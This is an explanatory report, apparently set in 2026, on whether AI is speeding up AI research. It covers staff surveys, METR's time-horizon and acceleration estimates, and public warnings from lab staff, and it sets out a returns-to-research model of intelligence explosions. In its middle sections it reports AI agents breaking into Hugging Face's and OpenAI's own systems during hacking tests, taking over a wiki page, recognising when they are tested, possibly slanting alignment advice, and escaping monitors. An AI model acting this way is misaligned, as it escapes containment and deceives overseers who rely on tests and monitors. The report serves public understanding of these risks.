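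But these were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence that the models improved, because each faced the same set of moments, but it doesn't show that Claude had better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

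Anthropic also had Claude judge whether its own coding sessions succeeded. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. A session counted as successful if the judge decided that the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. An AI judge could miss subtle mistakes that it would make itself, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month, but these factors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

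### How much faster research was going

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in early 2025 in which software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more, and that newly recruited developers took 4% less. The gain could be much higher among the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment. Some developers reported very large gains, but METR had already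 found such self-reports quite unreliable.

People also seem to overstate their gains when they think about speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Staff surveys can also mislead in the opposite direction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used one as part of a case about the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed this case and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

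Another approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. This avoids guessing what an hour of an agent's time is worth, but the evidence comes late because an improvement only shows up in a finished model. METR (2026) noted in July that it is also hard to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and extra computing power.

That autumn, Anthropic let METR's researchers interview employees and see about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as about 1.3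 to 3 times.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October, according to the website Globaia. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. AI was mostly helping human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

This is probably the best available estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research around the time of the September paper. It is well below the fourfold gain in the staff poll, but the two don't directly conflict. People can produce four times as much while the models improve only twice as fast, because computing power and human review still limit how much progress the extra work yields.

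However, outsiders can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, so even people with full access to the data found a wide range of answers plausible.

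Pachocki and other insiders could also watch their companies' *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training and helps forecast how strong a new model will be. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, going back to GPT-3.5, in November. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which said that companies rarely share this kind of data. In September, outsiders therefore had to judge the trend mainly from finished models. But the loss figures leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so they would not have been enough to determine how good the models were at research.

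### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known outside measure is METR's *time horizon*. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, works out how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take people about 12 hours. According to Anthropic, the time horizon used to double about every seven months but had more recently doubled about every four.

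If the length of the tasks AI systems can finish keeps doubling every four months, it will grow from 12 hours in March 2026 to roughly 1,300 hours by mid-2028, or about eight months of full-time work. At the older, slower rate, it would reach only about 174 hours, or one month. The forecast that AI systems will be able to finish months-long projects by mid-2028 therefore depends heavily on whether the recent, faster trend lasts.

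METR is also running out of tasks difficult enough for this measure. It found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure. Beyond that point, the forecast assumes that success on self-contained tasks of a day or two will extend to projects where people change the goals halfway through and nobody has written down what a good result looks like.

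Some evidence suggests that AI is improving fastest where its work is easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It also had the least data for detecting one, with only about a year of results from before companies began training models to reason at length.

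Passing an automatic check is easier than doing work that people would accept. Software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, would reject many of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests. A change can fix the intended bug and still be badly written or break something else.

"Shadow evaluations" of Claude Opus 4.8 came closer to real research. Researchers gave an agent the question behind each of two unpublished papers, without the findings. The agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and further credits for computing, and it couldn't look up the answers because they weren't online. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions and could tell a sound result from a merely plausible one, then graded its work. This is a much better test of research than fixing bugs, but two papers are far too few to estimate how much research AI can automate.

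More recent models also fell short on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the group tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Time horizons therefore probably overstate how much of a real job AI can take over, though they may still accurately reflect the direction and rough speed of improvement.

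### The Hugging Face incident and other misbehaviour

The companies had also seen their agents do things nobody had asked for. The most serious case known by September was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. The agents reached live systems that outside customers use. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published a report on the break-in.

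In the same month, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, then brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks.

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that a leading company could fail to contain a large number of agents. It is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because the agents were taking a hacking test, not improving AI systems. But automated research requires companies to run many agents with access to computing power and valuable code, so containment failures become more dangerous as automation advances.

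On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments. Over the following week, Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so total use hardly changed. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall, though one week at one company is limited evidence.

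Less serious problems were far more common. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of problematic incidents. That number means little unless we know how serious the incidents were and how much work the agents had done. About 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform alone, according to 박. If monitors block 0.002% of actions, as Anthropic's did in August, a billion actions would produce 20,000 blocks.

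Anthropic's figures also offer limited reassurance, because the true number of incidents could be higher than anyone inside the company knew. Its monitors covered every agent action, but the company did not say how often the monitors missed misbehaviour, and people reviewed only about 50 cases a week.

Outsiders also had to rely on the companies to report what they did find. In early September, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

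## Warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, July to September 2026

In the two months before the September paper, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic issued several public warnings about automated AI research. They broadly agreed on the danger, but their proposals ranged from developing tools that would make a slowdown possible to a temporary ban on making models more capable.

### The July letter

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,134 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number rose to 1,171 the next day and eventually to 1,386.

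The signatories start from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. They say it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but see a real risk that AI systems will improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them. Governments and companies might then want more time to strengthen security and oversight. But every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing the whole field.

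The signatories therefore ask only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

They describe a collective action problem in which a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, while the field hardly slows because the rivals carry on. The company might be glad to slow down if everyone else did, but it would need a way to check that they had. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind all of them at once, with a way to verify that a slowdown was happening. Some experts suggested a deal similar to nuclear arms control.

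The letter does not specify the tools. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, later proposed that the United States and China jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point, name a danger sign that should trigger a slowdown, or commit their employers to anything. Some news coverage missed this. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

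The US government was already intervening in the release of new models. In the two months before the letter, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The signatories wanted to build on the existing monitoring of releases, but that monitoring would not cover internal deployment.

Pachocki and Clark signed the letter, as did Song, their later co-author at Meta. Amodei, who did not co-write the September paper, also signed, as did at least three Anthropic co-founders besides him and Clark. Other signatories include Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Neither Horvitz nor anyone else at Microsoft is among the 20 people listed first on the letter's website.

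Some signatories added personal comments on matters the short text left unsettled. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate to slow down the race "to survive". Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the letter helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A researcher who privately favours slowing down may not dare to propose it until they know that rivals' staff agree. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

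### Pachocki's essay

Pachocki (2026) made a much fuller argument of his own in the essay *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on its website on 6 September. OpenAI published its figures on agent workdays the same day and had released its GPT-6 Astra model three days earlier, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Pachocki argues that AI is "grown more than designed". During training, a computer repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, and abilities emerge that nobody wrote into the system. Researchers can work out some of the small mechanisms inside, much as neuroscientists can with a brain, but they can't fully explain what the whole system does. Large training runs are therefore experiments, and the results sometimes surprise OpenAI. A model can be very useful or very dangerous without matching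 people at everything, and as models overtake people at more tasks, the results become harder to interpret and it gets harder to tell exactly how capable the models are.

The Chinese commentary account 底线思维 (2026), in *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住*, objected that the word "grown" shifts responsibility away from developers. It argued that people choose the objective and the data and can stop the training, so they may still be able to control a system they can't explain. That is a fair point about responsibility, but Pachocki's main worry is that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in situations its training didn't cover.

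He considers this the central difficulty of *alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards. He separates *goal alignment* (whether a system tries to do what people ask) from *value alignment* (whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict). Value alignment matters more to him in the long run because future systems will have to behave well in unfamiliar settings, whether or not they think anyone is watching.

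According to Pachocki, companies have two main ways of teaching good conduct. The first is to reward it directly. During training, another AI system usually compares the model's actions with written principles, and the model earns more reward for following them. This works well in ordinary cases but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but otherwise went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

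Companies can also rely on what a model learns during pretraining, when it is trained on a huge body of text. They can write extra text that encourages good conduct, or steer the model towards the better examples already there. But when they later train the model hard to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort thoughts that had seemed well-meaning until they justify whatever achieves the objective. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent hacking incidents involving another company's model.

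OpenAI checks whether its training has worked mainly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it solves a problem. Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less.

Pachocki also writes in the essay that, based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expects that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He gives no date, saying only that the next few years will probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023, and that AI systems will increasingly drive their own development. He doesn't describe the internal results, and the word "could" makes his claim weaker than a prediction that recursive self-improvement will happen.

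He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics if it tried, but that it prioritizes recursive self-improvement and automating alignment research because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't mean he thinks greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the field as a whole.

Near the end, Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling means using more computing power to train more capable models. The words "for much longer", which Constantin left out of the headline, imply that full speed might still be acceptable for a while. Pachocki doesn't say how long, so readers can't tell when OpenAI would be scaling irresponsibly by his standard.

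He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. He wants the companies' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to become standards that a company must meet before it continues development. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He says that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed", but that this won't be enough.

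Pachocki doesn't want companies to simply stop, mainly because people will need powerful AI for defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical systems. Later, defenders may need AI to stop rogue agents as they act or to protect people from engineered diseases. He also argues that safety research has usually advanced alongside AI in general. For instance, researchers couldn't read models' written reasoning until there were models that reasoned in writing.

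The defence argument has an obvious weakness, since every company can use it to justify keeping up with the others. 底线思维 called it a standard arms-race argument and said that someone who wants both to be fastest and to have everyone slow down will achieve only the first. Pachocki warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, but his main answer is the mandatory standards, which would also bind OpenAI. Until they exist, the essay leaves OpenAI to decide when to slow down.

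International standards would also need China's support, and 底线思维 advised against giving it. It argued that a slowdown would keep countries behind the leader from ever catching up, so China should keep to its own pace and treat safety as an ability to develop rather than a reason to slow down. One commentary doesn't represent Chinese policy, but the July letter's request for an international effort would have to overcome this objection.

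### Mowshowitz's criticisms

In *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the essay was probably the best account of the situation from inside a major lab. But he called Pachocki's hope of using automated researchers to solve alignment "the worst possible alignment plan", though he conceded it might be the only one people would accept. 底线思维 similarly complained that Pachocki wants to use an AI system he doesn't understand to solve the problem of not understanding AI systems.

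People can sometimes check a result, such as a mathematical proof, without understanding how someone reached it. In Anthropic's experiment with teams of Claude agents, people wrote the scoring rules beforehand, so they could judge the agents' methods. Nobody knows how to write such rules for the hard cases in alignment, so the objection is serious, but it doesn't rule out all automated safety research.

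Mowshowitz also disputed Pachocki's statement that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He thought Astra was better in some ways and perhaps not in others, and he would have preferred a specific figure, such as the percentage by which misbehaviour fell on typical tasks. "Better aligned" could mean that a model breaks fewer rules in everyday use, or that it would behave well with real power and no supervision. Fewer broken rules in everyday use don't guarantee good behaviour in that second situation.

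A deeper disagreement is over whether companies should teach models rules or good character. Mowshowitz argued that Pachocki treats OpenAI's written rules and Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character as two ways of giving a model goals. He thought only a model with good character would keep behaving well as it grew more capable, because rules are fragile. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon had argued that the distinction matters little for alignment. Pachocki's essay doesn't settle the question, because either of the two training methods it describes could teach rules or character.

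Mowshowitz's most practical criticism was that OpenAI still planned by default to move quickly towards recursive self-improvement. Pachocki had admitted that a company can choose which abilities to improve. Mowshowitz would have preferred improvements in mathematics or medical research, but he thought competition pushed companies away from such choices. He wanted OpenAI to turn its promises about slowing down into firm commitments under laws such as California's SB 53.

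Some OpenAI staff publicly supported the essay. Micah Carroll, who works on the company's preparations for recursive self-improvement, welcomed voluntary slowdowns but thought it was hard to rely on every company to slow down. He called for shared safety standards and a way for outsiders to see whether companies met them. Another employee wrote that Pachocki's attitude had always been common inside OpenAI but had not come through enough in its public communications.

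### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In seven posts, he accused both companies of irresponsibly racing to build self-improving *superintelligence* (AI that far surpasses people) and of "gambling with our lives".

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilization. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first despite the risk. Coxon thought a private company had no right to take that gamble. He argued that anyone who tried to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there was no better course.

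In his most widely quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is over. He added that many executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presented the sentence as Coxon's own claim, although he was describing his colleagues' beliefs. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", as quoted in *OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov’s Three Laws* (Parekh, 2026). He meant that people could lose control of AI by the end of 2027, but he gave no probability and did not say that everyone would be dead by then.

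Coxon made several suggestions, so Forlini's further complaint that he failed to say what anyone should do isn't quite fair. Coxon wrote that warnings such as the Hugging Face break-in had made agreements between American companies on pacing more realistic. He thought preventing a global race might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models. He also urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions instead of telling themselves that it would happen anyway. But he did not say who would impose the ban or when it would end, so Forlini was right that Coxon had no worked-out plan.

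The post about the end of the decade had 24.1 million views by 10 September, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), and a reply from an Anthropic colleague had 40.2 million. These counts include repeat views and people who scrolled past, but the story quickly spread beyond X. On 9 September, Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he was less afraid of what models could already do than of people using AI to make AI more intelligent. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days. The heads of frontier AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown themselves.

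### His colleagues' replies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half, and his reply received 40.2 million views. He agreed with Coxon and personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

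Hubinger didn't agree with everything in the posts. His ten-year period runs to 2036, whereas Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade. He also believed Anthropic was trying its best, while Coxon had accused it of acting irresponsibly. Both could be right, since a company can try its best at something it shouldn't do at all. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the missing plan as much prominence as the resignation. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. The removal made Hubinger's admission more awkward for the company.

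Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote on 9 September that Coxon's view was common among her peers. She added that there was no workable scientific plan yet for dealing with the risks from recursively self-improving AI. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, backed Coxon's claim about what researchers believed and said that preventing such a catastrophe had been his job. He also called on companies to pause by themselves, going further than Pachocki or the July letter.

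Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but that AI could go badly in several ways and people would be lucky to avoid them all at the current "frankly terrifying" pace. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would gladly give up his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival.

The replies that Zeteo collected support Coxon's claim that people inside the companies were afraid. They don't show how many were, because Zeteo was looking for people who had sounded the alarm. An employee who thought Coxon was wrong also had little to gain by contradicting him in front of tens of millions of readers, so the lack of open disagreement is weak evidence of what most staff believed.

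### Christiano and Selsam

Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on 9 September 2026. He was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's handling of risk. He wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In his view, the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

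Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented the statement as support for Coxon. Christiano doesn't mention Coxon, however. He refers to Pachocki's essay, and his argument adds some of the steps that Pachocki had left out:

1. AI companies may fully automate AI research soon. OpenAI's own target was about 18 months away, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
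2. Better AI researchers would then produce still better ones. He considered the evidence very uncertain, but thought this loop might be strong enough to overcome limits such as scarce computing power. Six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in nearly a decade.
3. Companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. This can teach them to seek power or hide what they have done, and recent incidents suggested to him that the danger was no longer only theoretical.
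4. If companies built superintelligence without much better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, in which case most people could die.

The argument depends heavily on the second step, because without it people would have more time to notice and correct the problems in the third. Christiano is very unsure when full automation will come and how strong the loop will be, which may help explain why his probabilities are fairly low for such an alarming conclusion.

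Christiano put the risk of a permanent loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the risk rises to about 6% in each of the second and third years if nothing goes wrong in the first. He presented them as a rough statement of his beliefs, without a precise model behind them. They can't be compared directly with Hubinger's estimate, which covers ten years and counts only human extinction. A permanent loss of control might leave many people alive.

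Christiano thought that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. But he wanted companies to act without waiting for it, by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risks and how well their safeguards worked. He wrote that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by behaviour and results they could verify.

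In mid-September another OpenAI researcher, Selsam (2026), argued in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that slowing down would not be enough. He had worked on AI for more than 15 years, almost five of them at OpenAI, where he helped develop ways to train models to reason in writing. He welcomed the proposals for outside oversight and international coordination, but he thought the public discussion had overlooked that models were getting too good at recognising tests.

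Selsam argued that models pick up unintended goals in training and often do extreme things to achieve them, and that a model able to overpower humanity would have many new ways of achieving its goals. He concluded that nobody should be confident a powerful model would stay within bounds once it realised that people could no longer constrain it. Testing the model beforehand would not settle the question, in his view, because it would know it was being tested and behave well. He wrote that AI companies may already have reached the highest level of capability at which reassuring test results can be trusted.

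This is a problem for Pachocki's plan for companies to scale only as fast as they gain confidence in safety. If Selsam is right, a slower pace would give researchers more time to run tests, but those tests would become less and less informative. Selsam also feared that models might already be close to slanting their advice on alignment, which would undermine Pachocki's hope of using automated researchers to solve it.

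If good behaviour in tests no longer counts as evidence, though, it is hard to say what would show that Selsam was wrong. Bad behaviour would still be informative, and he pointed to the recent attacks by groups of agents, in which some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. He argued that nobody would have predicted this behaviour, even knowing all the mistakes that had led to it.

He was more cautious about how far AI had already sped up research. AI had made coding dramatically faster, but people still had to interpret ambiguous experiments, decide what to scale and wait for large experiments to finish. He saw no clear trend yet in any of these. Even so, he thought models could improve dramatically again within a few years, perhaps faster than before, because each improvement makes them more useful for finding the next one.

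### What the speakers risked and could disclose

Current executives know the most but can't freely disclose what they know. Pachocki could tell readers that OpenAI's internal results pointed towards recursive self-improvement, but publishing those results might have helped competitors. He did disclose some unflattering information about the company, including that its ability to monitor its models was weakening.

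Pachocki doesn't seem to have risked his job, since OpenAI published the essay itself and Altman reposted it and called it important. Three days later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out the company's own call for mandatory national safety rules. The risk was mostly to OpenAI, because legislators can now quote its chief scientist if the company resists such rules or keeps scaling at full speed. According to Fortune, OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Pachocki presumably has a large say in those decisions, so outsiders can compare his conduct with his essay.

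Leaving his job at Anthropic made it easier for Coxon to accuse both companies by name. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said he had resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely about the industry. But former employees usually still have a duty to protect company secrets, and Coxon's posts contain no internal figures, documents, or incidents that weren't already public. He mainly disclosed how people at the companies talked in private. He has also lost his access, so his knowledge will soon be out of date.

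Hubinger, Wang and Selsam took a different risk by speaking individually while still working for the companies they were worried about. Their managers could hold it against them, which may be one reason Wang stressed that she was writing in a personal capacity. All three could confirm or correct Coxon's account from current experience, but like him they offered judgements and no internal data.

The people who signed the July letter each risked the least, because a company would find it hard to punish hundreds of employees at once and Anthropic's chief executive had also signed. They disclosed nothing internal, and the letter had to be short and general for so many people from rival companies to accept it. The signatures show that the concern had spread across several companies and reached their research leaders. The share of staff who agreed can't be determined from them, because the website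 doesn't record how many people read the letter and declined to sign.

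## The paper's argument that AI progress could suddenly accelerate

Pachocki and Christiano both wrote that AI systems might soon speed up their own development, but only Chan and colleagues show how they estimated the size of the effect. They argue that AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and that the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Four frictions could stop this from becoming an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time no matter how many researchers there are.

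### An automated workforce of millions

An AI company can run many copies of one system at once. Chan and colleagues estimate how many human researchers those copies would be worth once AI systems can do AI research as well as experts. Language models produce text in small pieces called *tokens*, so the estimate is a simple division:

1. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day.
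2. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10^5 (500,000) tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which counts here as one researcher's working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers.

A day's work could take from 2 million to 200 million tokens, because the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

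The ten trillion tokens are all that OpenAI could generate, so it would have to stop serving customers to run 20 million automated researchers. The estimate also assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate. Even if a day's work took a hundred times as many tokens, OpenAI could still run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers.

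This workforce could then grow without new chips. The price of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a company could run 100 times as many automated researchers for the same money after eight months to two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, so software improvements alone would take longer to achieve this. By comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

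Chan and colleagues illustrate why the extra researchers would matter by imagining that today's human researchers were a tenth as numerous or worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress, they say, would probably slow dramatically. That seems right, but ten times more researchers wouldn't necessarily speed progress up by as much. A company that lost nine-tenths of its staff would have to drop essential work, but if it grew tenfold, several teams might end up trying the same idea.

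### The condition for acceleration

Better computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips without causing an explosion. A feedback loop accelerates only if its gains exceed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken far more research labour over time, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

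Chan and colleagues describe this contest with an equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. λ (lambda) is the return on extra labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of improvement. If λ is lower, some researchers duplicate work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

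Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software itself. A company that makes its AI twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. So *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β), where *c* = *k*^λ.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

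The growth rate rises as the software gets better if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The *returns to research effort*, *r*, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates if *r* > 1. This means that each doubling of cumulative research effort must yield more than one doubling of software quality. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because software will run into computational and physical limits.

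The weakest step is *E* = *kA*. It makes sense for improvements that make AI cheaper to run, but many improvements make it more capable instead. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to these too, which they admit is "potentially questionable". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that a model based on efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He thinks such a model is something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

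### Tenfold speed in 17 months

The values for λ and β come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated them in 2025 from the history of three subfields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning. Averaged over the three, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The rest is arithmetic:

1. λ − β is 0.39, so every doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
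2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. This is a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone halves the computing power needed to train a model of given ability.
4. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

AI would then be improving at ten times its present rate, and could advance as far in roughly five weeks as it now does in twelve months.

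The 17 months begin when AI systems do all AI research, which had not happened by September 2026. The calculation assumes that progress starts at today's speed, so it leaves out any jump when millions of automated researchers start work.

Chan and colleagues give no range for the 17 months, although the figure is very sensitive to its inputs. Only the first row of this table comes from their paper. The other rows are new calculations using the same formula.

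| Inputs | Time to tenfold speed |
|---|---|
| As in the September paper | 17 months |
| λ = 1 and *r* unchanged | about 23 months |
| First doubling takes 9 months | about 34 months |
| λ − β = 0.1 | about 5 years |

The second row corrects an odd input in the paper, a λ of 1.40. This value means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas duplicated effort would have the opposite effect. Both Ord and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, restrict λ to 1 or less. The correction adds only about six months if *r* stays the same.

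The third row uses a slower rate of past progress. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of given ability 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, the requirement halved about every nine months, compared with the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use.

In the last row, *r* is still above 1, at about 1.1. But software quality would have to improve about ten-billion-fold before progress was ten times as fast, compared with a few hundredfold in the original calculation, and it might well reach its limits first. Davidson, Korinek and two colleagues found something similar when they modelled the whole economy. They explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (World Commerce Review) that if the feedback is only just strong enough for an explosion, its effects may take many decades to appear.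 An *r* above 1 therefore isn't enough to predict a sudden acceleration.

### How reliable the estimates of *r* are

It isn't certain that *r* is above 1 either. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90% intervals are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. The last two include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Tadepalli also lists an earlier estimate of 0.83, from computer chess.

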